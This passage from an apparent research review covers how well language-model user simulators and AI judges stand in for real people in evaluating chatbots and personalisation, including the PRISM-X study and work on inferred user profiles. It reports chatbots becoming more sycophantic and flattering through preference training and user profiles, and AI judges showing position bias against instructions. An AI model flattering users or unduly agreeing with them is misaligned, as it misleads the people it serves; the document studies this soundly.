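An obvious remedy for simulators that are too polite and too forthcoming is to tell them to behave differently. Zhou and colleagues tried this with GPT-5-mini on 50 tasks, using a new prompt that told the simulator to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors.

| Measure | People | Standard prompt | New prompt |
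|---|---|---|---|
| Messages with a polite expression | 11% | 44% | 28% |
| Share of all words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages with a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Messages expressing emotion | 1.3% | 1.3% | 0.7% |
| Average error in success rate, by difficulty | | 18 points | 29 points |
| User-Sim Index | | 70.9 | 64.6 |

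The simulator became less polite and held back more information, as intended, but it expressed too much uncertainty and less emotion than before. Its success rates also moved further from the human ones. The researchers describe this as a small first attempt that doesn't rule out that better prompts could work.

Seshadri and colleagues had mixed results with simpler changes. Limiting polite expressions to one or two per conversation reduced the simulator's error by 4.9 points for speakers of African American English and 6.2 for Indians, but increased it by 2.4 for speakers of Standard American English. In another test, they gave the simulator a typical first name and a home city from one of the three other countries. The error fell by 7.9 points for India, rose by 8.6 for Kenya and hardly changed for Nigeria. Some of these shifts may be noise, because the team re-sorted the tasks into difficulty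 levels after each change. After the politeness change alone, 11 of the 18 tasks changed level.

### Better results in tutoring and writing

Dou, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *SimulatorArena*, had more success by giving the simulator a profile of each user's habits. They collected 909 conversations between 107 crowdworkers and nine assistants. The workers either solved a maths problem with the assistant as a tutor or wrote a document with its help, then rated the assistant from 1 to 10. GPT-4o read each conversation and described the user, including their message length and how often they asked for clarification. It then played this user in a new conversation with the same assistant, and a later version of GPT-4o rated the result. A simulated conversation cost about 10 cents, compared with $5 to $7 for a real one.

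The researchers averaged the ratings within 27 groups, each covering one assistant at one level of maths difficulty or with one type of document. The Spearman correlation between simulated and human ratings was 0.77 for tutoring and 0.70 for documents. Without the profiles, the correlations were 0.61 and 0.55. They are quite different when the same ratings are compared one conversation at a time or averaged for each assistant.

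| What is compared | Tutoring | Documents |
|---|---|---|
| Single conversations (427 and 459) | 0.36 | 0.33 |
| Groups (27) | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| Assistants (9) | 0.88 | 0.37 |

The simulator ranked the nine assistants much as people did for tutoring but not for documents, mainly because people rated most of the assistants almost equally on documents. Seven of the nine averaged between 8.45 and 8.82, and only two small, older models did clearly worse. Pearson's correlation for documents was much higher than the rank correlation, at 0.93, probably because people and simulators both gave the weak models lower ratings.

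The researchers later used simulators to rank 18 assistants, including newer ones such as GPT-5. In document writing, 17 of them scored between 8.82 and 9.10 on interaction quality. The comparison with people offers little support for ranking assistants whose scores are so close.

The low correlation for single conversations is partly due to differences between people. When two workers wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings differed 78.5% of the time, and by more than one point 41.9% of the time. No simulator could match both workers when their ratings differed. Still, a correlation of 0.77 between group averages is no evidence that a simulation of a specific person would judge as that person does.

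Some of the disagreement comes from the AI rater rather than the simulated user. When GPT-4o rated the real conversations, its group averages correlated with people's at 0.83 for tutoring and 0.89 for documents. When simulated users also replaced the real ones, the correlations fell to 0.77 and 0.70. Simulating the users therefore reduced accuracy a little in tutoring but considerably more in document writing.

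These correlations may be too high, because each profile came from the same conversation that the simulator was supposed to reproduce. If a poor tutor frustrated a student, GPT-4o might describe the student as easily frustrated, and the simulated student would then be frustrated with the same tutor. The ratings would agree partly because the profile revealed how the first conversation had gone. A stricter test would build the profile from one conversation and use it to predict the person's rating of another assistant. Dou and colleagues also tried several kinds of profile and highlighted the one with the highest correlation for each task, which favours results that are high by chance.

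### Testing the tests with deliberate faults

Researchers now have several suites of metrics for deciding whether a simulator is realistic enough. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (Zhou, Hsu and colleagues, November 2026) tested these suites by deliberately breaking a simulator. The team is not the one behind the Sim2Real study. All eight authors list Arena as an affiliation, and Arena has an interest in showing the weaknesses of simulated users because its business is evaluation based on human votes.

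The researchers started from real sessions in which people worked with an agent to make things such as web apps, games and documents. A language model wrote a profile of each user, and another simulated that user in a new session with a different agent. The researchers then repeated the session with one of ten faults added to the simulator.

| Fault | Change in the simulated user |
|---|---|
| Favouritism | Excuses one agent's mistakes and praises it more |
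| Lasting dissatisfaction | Stays critical because the original agent had disappointed the user |
| Approving broken work | Accepts results with errors or missing parts |
| Stopping early | Ends after about half the usual number of turns |
| Front-loading | States every requirement in the first two messages |
| Changed goal | Asks for a plausible but different product |
| Lost constraints | Forgets the user's firm requirements |
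| Changed style | Writes in a contrasting manner |
| Debugging | Diagnoses faults and suggests fixes, as an engineer would |
| Changed language | Switches language after the opening request |

A suite caught a fault if at least one of its metrics reliably gave the faulty simulator a lower score than the normal one. The metrics from *SimulatorArena* caught six of the ten faults. Of two suites from 2026, VISTA caught five and SWE-Together caught six. Some faults raised the scores. The combined *SimulatorArena* score was higher for the normal simulator than for the one that approved broken work in only 34% of paired sessions, and VISTA's was higher in 37%, with ties counted as half.

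All three suites missed the simulator that favoured one agent. Such a simulator keeps the original person's goal, requirements and writing style, so each conversation can look realistic by itself. The bias is visible only when someone compares how the simulator treats different agents. This is one of the most damaging faults for an evaluation because it produces unequal errors, which can reverse a ranking.

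The team's own suite caught all ten faults, but this is less impressive because the same people designed the faults and the suite. The suite detected one fault, favouritism, by comparing the ranking of agents from simulated sessions with a ranking based on real users. The fault lowered agreement between the rankings (Kendall's tau) by only 0.04. The corresponding *SimulatorArena* metric fell by 0.03 and missed the fault only because the margin of error for that drop included zero.

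A faulty simulator can also look more human than a normal one. The normal simulated users talked longer than real users. Forcing them to stop early brought their sessions closer to the real length and raised the team's own score for group behaviour, even though they now left before the work was finished.

Even simulators with no added fault sometimes failed to distinguish good work from bad. In one session, the user wanted a name, logo, description and banner for a YouTube channel. One agent delivered the logo and banner as image files, while another supplied only written prompts for the user to paste into an image generator. The simulated user called both packages "perfect".

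Zhou, Hsu and colleagues compared six simulators on 351 real sessions in 23 languages. They scored each simulator from 0 to 100 on how closely its ranking of nine agents matched real users' ranking, how closely its simulated users as a group behaved like real ones, and how well each simulated user kept the original person's goal, requirements and manner.

| Simulator | Ranking of agents | Group behaviour | Match to the individual |
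|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 with profiles | 47 | 87 | 83 |
| *SimulatorArena* method with GPT-5-mini | 57 | 79 | 74 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra with profiles | 42 | 73 | 84 |
| Luna with profiles | 40 | 72 | 78 |
| τ²-bench method with GPT-4.1 | 33 | 82 | 74 |
| MIMESIS-9B, a specially trained simulator | 27 | 82 | 61 |

No simulator led on all three measures. The ranking score also depends partly on AI judgment. Claude Sonnet 4.6 labelled both real and simulated users' messages as accepting, correcting or rejecting the agent's work. The reference ranking came from the labels on real users' messages, although Arena had access to human votes. If the model mislabelled reactions to a particular agent, the mistake could affect both rankings and make them agree more than they should.

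Even with this possible advantage, the *SimulatorArena* method ordered only 30 of the 36 pairs of agents as the reference did. Claude Sonnet 5 matched real users more closely on both measures of behaviour but ordered only 26 pairs correctly.

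## The same people and their simulated versions: the PRISM-X experiment

In the customer-service studies, people and language models both played invented customers. *PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) instead asked people for their own preferences. In the experiment, 530 participants compared four chatbots, two of which had learned from the participants' earlier choices. The researchers then repeated the comparison with GPT-4o in each participant's place.

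### Two years between training and testing

The earlier choices came from PRISM. In 2023, 1,500 people from 75 countries described themselves in a survey and wrote a few sentences about how an AI should behave. They then talked with chatbots, often about their values or a controversial subject. Up to four language models answered a person's first message, the person rated each answer on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect", and the conversation continued with the highest-rated model. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) links every rating to a pseudonymous ID and a profile of the person who gave it, so researchers can train a chatbot on someone's choices and later ask the same person to judge it.

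In September 2025, 530 of these people, from 52 countries, returned to do that. They made these held-out judgments almost two years after the choices used for training. By then, the share who used language models daily had risen from 5.3% to 32.3%, but their stated wishes had changed much less. When Kirk and colleagues showed them what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% agreed that it still reflected their preferences.

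The participants compared four chatbots:

- The generic chatbot was Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta, without further training.
- The pooled chatbot was the same model after training on the preferences of everyone in PRISM.
- The individual chatbot had the same training, plus a small set of numbers learned from each user's own choices.
- The prompted chatbot had no further training. It received a description of the user with every message, containing either basic demographics or a fuller summary that GPT-4o had written from the user's PRISM data. Half the participants got an 8-billion-parameter version and half a 70-billion-parameter one.

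Both trained chatbots learned by direct preference optimisation, which does without a separate reward model. It defines the reward of an answer $a$ to a prompt $q$ by how much more probable the answer has become since training began:

$$R(q,a) = \beta \ln \frac{\pi(a \mid q)}{\pi_0(a \mid q)}$$

Here $\pi_0$ is the original chatbot, $\pi$ is the one in training, and $\beta$ was 0.5. Training fits these rewards to the recorded choices with the Bradley–Terry formula. If the chatbot has doubled the probability of the chosen answer and halved that of the rejected one, the rewards differ by 0.69, and the formula gives the recorded choice a probability of 67%.

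For the individual chatbot, the probability of an answer also depends on the user. *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) introduced the method, which places a few learned vectors before the conversation, where they act like extra words of input. PRISM-X used ten vectors per user, and each user's set was a weighted mix of ten shared sets. Only the ten weights were specific to each person, and they were learned from that person's choices. PRISM has about five conversations per person, so there was little data for learning more.

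### What people preferred

Each participant completed four rounds: one on any topic, one on something important to them, one on a controversy, and one on their emotional wellbeing, a subject PRISM had not covered. In each round, the participant sent one message to all four chatbots and picked the best reply. After talking with all four side by side for at least two minutes, they ranked the chatbots, rated them from 0 to 100, and named the most they would pay for a weekly subscription. The chatbots had neutral labels such as "Model A", reassigned in every round.

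| Chatbot | Best first reply | Odds of ranking first, relative to generic | Rating, relative to generic | Weekly price, relative to generic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 31.8% | 1.7 | +5.8 | +$0.43 |
| Pooled | 28.5% | 1.6 | +4.3 | +$0.33 |
| Generic | 22.0% | 1 | 0 | $0 |
| Prompted | 17.7% | 0.8 | −3.6 | −$0.22 |

Training on human preferences clearly helped, about as much on emotional wellbeing as on the topics PRISM had covered, but tailoring it to each person added very little. From the full rankings, Kirk and colleagues estimate that a participant would rank the individual chatbot above the pooled one 51% of the time, with an uncertainty range that includes 50%.

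On the rating scale, the individual chatbot led the pooled one by 1.5 points, which was statistically significant. But this lead depends on how the analysis handles error messages, which the chatbots sometimes returned instead of an answer. The pooled chatbot did so most often, and an error in the first reply lowered a chatbot's rating by about 56 points. The 1.5-point figure is adjusted for these errors. When the researchers instead dropped every round that contained one, the lead fell to 0.7 points, well within the margin of error. The individual chatbot's small advantage on first replies didn't shrink in this way, but it was only borderline significant.

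The researchers suggest that most users share enough preferences to benefit from the same training. Pooled training can also adapt to people indirectly. If users who ask about religion tend to prefer one style and users who ask about careers tend to prefer another, the chatbot can learn to match its style to the topic without knowing who is asking.

### Why the profiles didn't help

The prompted chatbot did worse than the generic chatbot, which had no personalisation, although its descriptions took 17 to 58 times as many tokens as the individual chatbot's ten vectors. One reason is that its answers were shorter. Its first replies averaged 262 characters, against 306 for the generic chatbot and 355 for the two trained ones. With length held constant, its disadvantage disappeared in choices and rankings and fell from 3.6 points to 2.0 in ratings.

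The model's size may be another reason. Participants rated the 70-billion-parameter version about 6 points lower than others rated the 8-billion-parameter version, while the type of description made little difference. A footnote in the paper attributes a similar gap to the type of description, so the role of size is uncertain. The experiment had no large chatbot without a description, so it can't separate the effect of the description from that of the larger model. By my reckoning from the regression figures, participants rated the small prompted chatbot about a point lower than the generic one, which differed only in having no description. That difference is too small to count as clear harm.

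Kirk and colleagues expect prompting to work better with the most capable models and better-designed prompts. Even then, profiles can have drawbacks. *Evaluating the Hidden Costs of Personalization in Large Language Models* reports that, in automated tests of 13 language models, user profiles and stored memories made the models more sycophantic and more likely to personalise answers when personalisation was irrelevant.

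### Length and flattery

To find out what people liked about the trained chatbots, the researchers had another language model, GPT-5.4, score every conversation from 1 to 10 on several traits. Sycophancy meant excessive agreement and unearned flattery. Relationship-seeking meant acting as a friend instead of a tool, for example by claiming shared experiences. Specificity meant concrete content suited to the user's situation.

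| Trait | Increase with training | Rating points per unit of the trait | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | 0.46 | 4.9 | 2.2 |
| Length of the whole conversation (hundreds of characters) | 3.0 | 0.64 | 1.9 |
| Sycophancy | 0.50 | 2.3 | 1.1 |
| Relationship-seeking | 0.63 | 1.1 | 0.7 |

The last column is the product of the first two. If the associations were causal, the four traits together would explain about 6 of the roughly 7 points by which the trained chatbots led the untrained ones. Specificity and length would account for most of that, and sycophancy for about one point.

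The link between length and preference may not be causal, because people may talk longer with a chatbot they already like. First replies avoid this problem, since participants chose among them before the conversations diverged. Each extra 100 characters in a first reply was associated with 1.57 times the odds of being chosen. With length held constant, the pooled chatbot lost its advantage over the generic chatbot on first replies, while the individual chatbot kept a small advantage.

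The trait scores are also a proxy, since GPT-5.4 assigned them. It gave nearly the same scores when it graded a sample of conversations again, but the researchers report no comparison with human graders, so what it counted as flattery may have struck some participants as ordinary kindness. It is also unclear whether choices made after a few minutes are the right standard.

### GPT-4o in the participants' place

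For the simulation, GPT-4o received each participant's demographics, self-description and written wishes for an AI, but not their past choices. In one version, it read the four real transcripts from a participant's round and ranked them in that person's place. In the other, it received the topic instruction but no transcripts, held its own conversations with the four chatbots, and ranked those. The researchers compared its rankings with the participants' in 1,855 error-free rounds.

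They first compared averages, using the Plackett–Luce model, which extends Bradley–Terry from pairs to rankings. It gives each chatbot $j$ a positive worth $\lambda_j$, and the chance that the chatbot ranks first is its share of the total:

$$P(j \text{ ranks first}) = \frac{\lambda_j}{\sum_k \lambda_k}$$

The worths from people's rankings, scaled to add up to 1, were 0.31 for the individual chatbot, 0.30 for the pooled one, 0.22 for the generic one and 0.17 for the prompted one. The worths from GPT-4o's rankings correlated with these at 0.99 when it read the real transcripts and at 0.98 when it held its own conversations. GPT-4o matched the human order when it held its own conversations, but put the pooled chatbot ahead of the individual one when it read the real transcripts.

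These correlations are less impressive than they look, because each rests on only four data points and two of the chatbots were clearly better than the others. A simulator that distinguished the trained chatbots from the untrained ones, but gave both chatbots in each pair the same score, would achieve a correlation of about 0.95. The average length in characters of the chatbots' first replies correlates with the human worths at about 0.99, which is as good as GPT-4o's result.

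The sizes of the worths support the simulation more strongly. GPT-4o's typical error was only 0.010 to 0.012, so it reproduced both the rough order of the chatbots and the gaps between them. A developer using the simulation would have judged correctly whether preference training was worthwhile. The two simulations disagreed about which kind of training was better, though people barely distinguished between the two kinds either.

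Individual tuning looked much better in an earlier simulation. When Li and colleagues introduced the method, they tested it on PRISM, with GPT-4o playing the users and judging the replies. In the version closest to the one in PRISM-X, GPT-4o favoured the individually tuned chatbot over one with pooled training in 65.4% of 256 turns from 70 users. Among PRISM-X participants who picked one of these two kinds of chatbot for its first reply, about 53% picked the individually tuned one.

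The design of the earlier test probably explains more of the difference than GPT-4o does. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o's own conversations gave worths so close to the human ones that it can't have chosen the individual chatbot more than about 54% of the time. The earlier test counted ties as wins for both sides, used an older Llama model, and showed GPT-4o the user's feedback on the conversation in question. Its result was also unstable, since the same version had won only 51.3% of 76 turns in a smaller test with 20 users.

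### Why the averages matched

People and GPT-4o favored many of the same traits in answers. Both were more likely to rank an answer first if it was longer, more specific or more sycophantic, and the effects were similar in size. The main exception was relationship-seeking, which GPT-4o, after its own conversations, favored less than people did. These shared preferences are enough to reproduce an average ranking, even if the simulator captures nothing about individuals.

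Equal errors also cancel in a comparison, as Zerhoudi found in *Wrong Together* (2026) with six language models that simulated answers to opinion questions from 12 countries. In PRISM-X, the order in which GPT-4o saw the chatbots strongly affected its rankings, but the researchers had randomised the order. The table shows the share of rounds in which the chatbot in each position ranked first, which would be 25% without bias.

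| Position | People | GPT-4o, real transcripts | GPT-4o, own conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 24.1% | 33.8% | 44.9% |
| Last | 28.6% | 15.0% | 7.2% |

GPT-4o showed this bias even though it was instructed to ignore the order when ranking. After its own conversations, the gap between the first and last positions was 38 points. The most and least popular chatbots differed by only 14 points in people's choice of the best first reply. If the generic chatbot had always come first, it could easily have won. Randomising the order gave every chatbot the same share of good and bad positions, so the bias largely cancelled out in the averages.

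The effect of the order in which options are listed does not cancel out in a single ranking. If a participant's favourite happened to be listed last, GPT-4o was unlikely to name it. Ranking each set several times in different orders and averaging the results, much as Puech and colleagues did for their simulated students, would probably have improved the predictions for individuals.

### Predicting one person's ranking

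The researchers measured accuracy for individuals by calculating Kendall's tau between GPT-4o's ranking and the participant's ranking in each round. They also checked how often GPT-4o identified the participant's favourite. For the self-consistency baseline, they turned each participant's 0-to-100 ratings into a ranking and compared it with the ranking the participant gave directly.

| Prediction | Tau | Favourite identified |
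|---|---|---|
| The participant's own ratings | 0.57 | 68.8% |
| GPT-4o, real transcripts | 0.22 | 40.1% |
| The average human ranking, for everyone | about 0.18 | about 32% |
| GPT-4o, own conversations | 0.11 | 32.3% |
| Chance | 0 | 25% |

GPT-4o ranked about 61% of chatbot pairs in the same order as the participant when it read the real transcripts, and 56% after holding its own conversations. Both figures were above chance but below the 78% reached by the participants' own ratings.

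The paper does not report figures for the average human ranking, but they follow from its estimates of how often each chatbot beat each of the others. They are a more revealing comparison than chance. Giving every participant the average ranking would have matched individuals' rankings better than GPT-4o did after its own conversations. With the real transcripts, GPT-4o beat the average ranking only slightly on tau, but by more in picking the favourite. Most of its success on tau could therefore come from knowing what people like in general.

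He and colleagues found a similar limit even though they gave the language model examples of each annotator's judgments. Its predictions were not significantly better than always guessing the annotator's most common answer, but they did contain some information about the individual. When an annotator disagreed with the majority, which happened in 20% to 23% of cases, the predictions matched the annotator 36% to 37% of the time. Predicting the majority view would have been wrong in all of these cases.

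The self-consistency baseline in PRISM-X favors people because participants rated the chatbots just after ranking them, with the same conversations in mind, and could remember their ranking. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, people agreed with themselves 68% of the time after three days, which corresponds to a tau of only 0.36. The tasks differ too much for an exact comparison, but measuring the baseline after a delay would probably narrow the gap without closing it.

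The baseline isn't directly comparable with the results from GPT-4o's own conversations, because GPT-4o had talked about something else, and even the real participant might have ranked the chatbots differently after another conversation. A fairer baseline would have participants hold a second conversation on the same kind of topic and rank the chatbots again. The researchers also gave GPT-4o the participant's actual opening message, but tau stayed at about 0.1, so the choice of topic alone doesn't explain the poor result.

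These figures also come from an old simulator with a simple prompt. GPT-4o, released in 2024, ranked each set of conversations only once and explained its ranking afterwards instead of reasoning first. Kirk and colleagues present the results as a test of this common approach, not of the best possible simulation. A newer model may predict individuals better, although recent models tested by Zhou, Hsu and colleagues still ordered many pairs of agents differently from real users.

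### Different conversations

GPT-4o tended to raise familiar policy debates, such as universal basic income and remote work. Subjects that only people raised included abortion, immigration to the UK, the war between Israel and the Palestinians, and events after GPT-4o's training ended. The simulated users also resembled one another far more than the participants did, especially on emotional wellbeing, where people's conversations varied most. An evaluation with simulated users could miss a chatbot's failures on sensitive or recent subjects even if the average score were accurate.

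GPT-5.4 also scored the users' own messages from 1 to 10.

| Trait of the user's messages | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy towards the chatbot | 1.2 | 3.4 |
| Relationship-seeking | 2.2 | 4.4 |
| Self-disclosure | 2.5 | 3.9 |
| Repeating details from the profile | 1.4 | 3.6 |
| Naturalness | 7.3 | 2.3 |

These differences resemble those between people and simulated customers, but here the chatbots' behaviour also changed. With simulated users, the chatbots scored 0.41 points higher on sycophancy, 0.85 higher on specificity and 1.25 higher on willingness to give opinions. The rise in sycophancy is almost as large as the 0.50 points that preference training added. A test with simulated users could therefore misstate how sycophantic a chatbot is, even if it ranked several chatbots correctly.

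The researchers then tested whether each side's behaviour predicted the other's in conversations of at least three turns with the two trained chatbots. When a real user's message was one point more sycophantic, the chatbot's reply was 0.15 points more sycophantic on average, after allowing for its previous reply. When GPT-4o played the user, the reply was 0.08 points less sycophantic. A one-point increase in the chatbot's sycophancy predicted a 0.06-point increase in the next user message, whether a person or GPT-4o wrote it. More relationship-seeking by people also predicted more by the chatbots, and vice versa, but more by GPT-4o predicted slightly less by the chatbot.

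These effects are small, and the study can't establish that one message caused the change in the next. About 90% of people's conversations had the lowest possible score for user sycophancy, so the human estimate depends on the few that scored higher. Still, the opposite signs matter for anyone using simulated users to study how flattery builds up over a long conversation. The simulated conversations alone would have suggested that chatbots become less flattering when a user flatters them, whereas in the conversations with people, flattery from either side tended to be followed by more from the other.

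## Inferred profiles checked against people

Participants in PRISM-X described themselves in a survey, but a chatbot prompted with their profiles did no better than a generic one. Most services have no such survey and must infer a profile from past chats. Zhang and colleagues had people check each of the three steps in this task: extracting traits from conversations, deciding which traits matter for a new request, and using them in an answer.

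### Extracting traits from chats

The conversations came from WildChat, a public collection of real exchanges with ChatGPT. WildChat doesn't identify its users, so the researchers treated all chats from one internet address as one person's, although a household or an office can share an address. Llama 3.3, an open model from Meta, read each history and listed the user's lasting characteristics and preferences. It did the same for invented users from three synthetic datasets.

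Three annotators read the chats and marked each of 1,983 traits as sensible, uncertain or unsupported. They flagged 1,225 as uncertain or unsupported. Compared with synthetic conversations, real ones had problems in an additional 22% of traits. GPT-5.4 then sorted the flagged traits by type of error.

| Problem | Share | Example or description |
|---|---|---|
| Overgeneralisation | 53.9% | One translation request became "is learning French" |
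| Missing evidence | 20.3% | Nothing in the excerpt supports the trait |
| Task mistaken for the person | 16.1% | A fictional cover letter became "has five years of marketing experience" |
| Trait that only describes the current task | 6.0% | The trait makes no sense outside that conversation |
| Other | 3.7% | |

These results look much worse than those of Li and colleagues, who found support in users' posts for 88% of the claims in their profiles. But their check required only one supporting post per claim. A post about taking 5,252 photographs in one night supports the label "Photography Lover", even if the writer never took photographs again. Neither check can establish whether a user really has a trait, because nobody asked the users. For example, the person who wanted one French translation may be learning French.

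Many of the errors seem fixable. Zhang and colleagues trained a small classifier on the annotators' labels, and it caught 93% of the problematic traits, although about 41% of the traits it flagged were fine. When they sent flagged traits back to Llama for revision, the share that people accepted rose from 58% to over 90% in a test on 250 traits. Some of that gain may come from vaguer wording, which is easier to accept but less useful for tailoring an answer.

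### Choosing which traits matter

For the second step, the researchers paired 41 requests from a public dataset with traits of the WildChat users. Three people and five language models then judged, for each of 3,969 pairs, whether the trait should affect the answer at all. The models agreed much more closely with one another (kappa 0.60) than with the people (kappa 0.30).

Much of the disagreement comes from the models calling traits relevant more often than people did. Each person called about 20% of the traits relevant, while the models called 40% to 60% relevant. Based on its accuracy figures, Claude Sonnet 4.6 would pick about 40 traits out of 100 if the majority of people picked 18. Its picks would include 15 of those 18 and 25 that the majority considered irrelevant. Even the human figure of 20% is probably high for an ordinary request, because Llama had already removed combinations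 of user and request with fewer than two potentially relevant traits.

One request was for the difference between a mode and a scale in music theory. Qwen3-4B, a small open model, labeled the trait "the user is a creative individual" as relevant because such a person might like examples from creative work. After reinforcement learning on the annotators' majority votes, the same model rejected the trait on the grounds that it should not change a factual answer. Its precision, the share of its chosen traits that people also chose, rose from 27% to 61%. Changing the instructions had helped very little. People's standard of relevance can therefore be learned to some extent, but the same three annotators also supplied the test votes, so the model may have learned their particular standard.

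### Using traits in an answer

In the third step, five language models wrote answers using only traits that most of the annotators had marked as relevant. This restriction removed the errors of the second step and should have favoured personalisation. The same three annotators saw the profile, the request, and a generic and a personalised answer in random order. For each trait, they rated their preference from 1 (strongly prefer the generic answer) to 5 (strongly prefer the personalised one).

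They judged 54.6% of the personalised answers to be no better than the generic ones. Their average rating was 3.18, just above the neutral 3. The same five models, acting as judges, gave averages from 3.41 to 4.02, overstating the average benefit of personalisation by a factor of roughly two to six.

They did better at telling which answers benefited more. Their ratings correlated with the average human rating at 0.11 to 0.38, which sounds poor, but the people's own ratings correlated with one another at only 0.325. If a fourth annotator agreed with the others to the same degree, that person's ratings would correlate with the average of the three at about

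$$\frac{r}{\sqrt{(1+2r)/3}} = \frac{0.325}{\sqrt{0.55}} \approx 0.44$$

The best AI judge, Llama 3.3, came fairly close to this. It also gave the most generous scores, so a judge can rank answers reasonably well and still badly overstate how good they are.

One cause of the inflated ratings is that some models give higher ratings to visible personalisation. An answer that opens with "Given your interest in machine learning" looks tailored even if the rest is generic. People's ratings differed by only 0.03 points between answers that mentioned a trait and answers that didn't, but several of the open models rated the answers that mentioned one higher.

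The models that mentioned traits most often in their own answers also tended to reward mentions most as judges, with a rank correlation of 0.90. With only five models, this means the two rankings differed by a single swap of neighbours, and random rankings would match at least that closely about one time in 24. At the low end, Claude Sonnet 4.6 mentioned traits in only 5% of its answers and marked down other answers that did so by 0.39 points, a much stronger reaction than people had. A model's writing habits and its preferences as a judge may come from the same training. If so, using one model both to write and to judge answers has a similar flaw to letting a reward model grade the answers it guided.

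All the human judges in this study were third parties. The traits belonged to WildChat users, the requests came from elsewhere, and the users never saw the answers. A reference to someone's health might seem considerate to an annotator and intrusive to the user, or the other way round. The 54.6% is therefore good evidence that AI judges are more generous than human outsiders, but it doesn't measure how often users would benefit.

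### Researchers judge reports made for them

*Language Models Don't Know What You Want* describes an evaluation in which users judged MyScholarQA, a tool the team built to answer research questions by searching for papers and writing a report with citations. The tool infers a profile from papers the user selects, then suggests actions such as adding a section on metrics. The user can edit or reject these suggestions before the tool writes a report that follows the ones that remain.

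The researchers first tested the tool in the usual way, with simulated users and an AI judge. Given a profile, the judge chose personalised suggestions over generic ones in 91% to 95% of cases, depending on the model that wrote them. One researcher made the same kind of choice without seeing the judge's verdicts and agreed with it 93% of the time. Yet in an early study, five real users liked personalised and generic suggestions about equally, at around 60%. The tasks differed and five people are very few, but the contrast makes sense because the judge had to pick the suggestions that fitted a profile, while the users wanted help with a question.

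In the main study, 21 computer scientists each brought five papers and three questions of their own. In 90-minute sessions, they reviewed their profiles, chose actions and rated the reports while thinking aloud. They were satisfied in 73% of 1,044 judgments. The table lists their most common complaints, each as a share of all complaints about the same kind of output.

| Output | Common complaints |
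|---|---|
| Profile | Terms or details that don't fit the person's field (27.6%); a claim that is true of only some of the papers (17.9%); a habit that everyone in the field shares (12.8%); a false contrast, such as "You are X, not Y" (12.2%) |
| Suggested actions | Too narrow (43.8%); too far from the question (23.6%) |
| Report | Too vague (38.0%); wrong format (25.3%); part of the requested action ignored (22.8%) |

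The AI judge found that personalised suggestions conflicted with the question more often than generic ones, which was an early sign of one of these nine problems, the off-topic suggestions. The researchers therefore overstate slightly when they say their automatic measures missed all nine. But only the user could have reported some of the less common problems, such as a profile statement that was true of the papers but concerned something the user didn't care about.

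The team then tested whether AI judges could predict the complaints. For each kind of complaint, they matched each output a user had disliked with two the same user had liked, so always guessing "satisfied" would be right two-thirds of the time. Four language models received the context the users had seen, a definition of the problem and six examples. None did significantly better than always guessing "satisfied". Giving fewer examples, or asking only whether the user would be satisfied, didn't help.

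This evidence is weaker than it sounds, because the tests were small. Some probably had fewer than 60 cases, judging by the complaint rates, so they could have missed a judge's modest ability to predict satisfaction. The models also hadn't been trained on users' ratings, which the researchers suggest as a next step.

The users' ratings have limits too. Participants judged the reports straight away, before using them in their research. Their choices also partly reflected what they thought the tool could do. One participant avoided complex actions until the tool seemed to have "understood the basics".

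### When annotators and judges read the same profile

Other papers report that AI judges agree with people on personalised answers at least 90% of the time. In one of them, *Whose Boat Does it Float?* (Balepur, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2025), language models described in a sentence the kind of user who would prefer a given answer over another. GPT-4o then read the description and guessed which answer that user would choose. It agreed with three doctoral students 90% of the time. In this study and the two others in the table, the annotators and the judge worked from the same description of the user.

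| Study | Agreement | What the annotators saw | What they judged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ma and colleagues | 97.5% | A list of points the user wanted covered | How well each answer covered the points |
| Li and colleagues | 90.1% | A profile from Bluesky and somebody else's question | Which answer was more personalised and useful |
| Balepur and colleagues | 90% | A one-sentence description of an inferred user | Which answer that user would prefer |

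The 97.5% comes from Personalized RewardBench, which pairs an answer written to follow a user's list with one written to avoid it. Five annotators scored the answers, and the team rewrote any that the annotators criticised until every pair passed. On a scale from 1 to 5, the answers written to follow the list scored 4.8 to 4.9 for covering it, and the others scored 1.4 to 1.5. With such a large difference, a judge given the list will seldom choose the wrong answer. The judge contradicted the annotators outright in only 9 of 2,830 pairs, and most of the other disagreements were pairs it scored as ties.

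In the same benchmark, Gemini 3 Flash chose the intended answer in 98% to 99% of cases with the list, but in only 72% to 76% without it. A real assistant doesn't have a list and must work out what the user wants. People and the judge can also agree on which answer is better but disagree on how good it is. With all scores rescaled to run from 0 to 1, people gave the answers that avoided the list an average of 0.12, and the judge gave them 0.39.

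In Li and colleagues' test on a benchmark called URS Bench, the questions didn't come from the people in the profiles. One of their training examples combines a request for ten names for an orange cat with the profile of an intensive-care doctor who loves football and Brussels sprouts. The tailored answer suggests "Cortisol", "Maradona" and "Brussel". An annotator can see that these names fit the profile, but not whether the doctor would like them. Li and colleagues found that their models sometimes treated a profile as something they had to use. For example, one model framed an answer about hazardous incidents around the user's interest in *Barbie*.

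Agreement with annotators does limit how wrong a judge can be, but only relative to the annotators. Let $A$ be the share of two-way choices on which the judge and the annotators agree, and let $a_J$ and $a_R$ be the shares on which each matches the real person's choice. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so

$$|a_J - a_R| \le 1 - A$$

When the judge agrees with the annotators 90% of the time, its accuracy is within 10 points of theirs. If the annotators are right about the person 63% of the time, the judge is right between 53% and 73% of the time. So high agreement shows that the judge can replace these annotators in applying a profile or a list, but finding out how often the annotators are right requires asking the person.

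In 2024, Dong and colleagues checked judgments against people's own answers and found that outsiders and GPT-4 were each right in about 63% of the opinion-survey cases compared. GPT-4's accuracy varied widely with the test. It was right 95% of the time on a set of Reddit posts in which one option openly reflected a listed trait and the other didn't, but only 59% of the time on responses to distressing news articles, where the profile offered little help. The researchers describe the Reddit task as closer to following instructions than to personalisation. The same could be said of choosing between answers written to cover or avoid a list.

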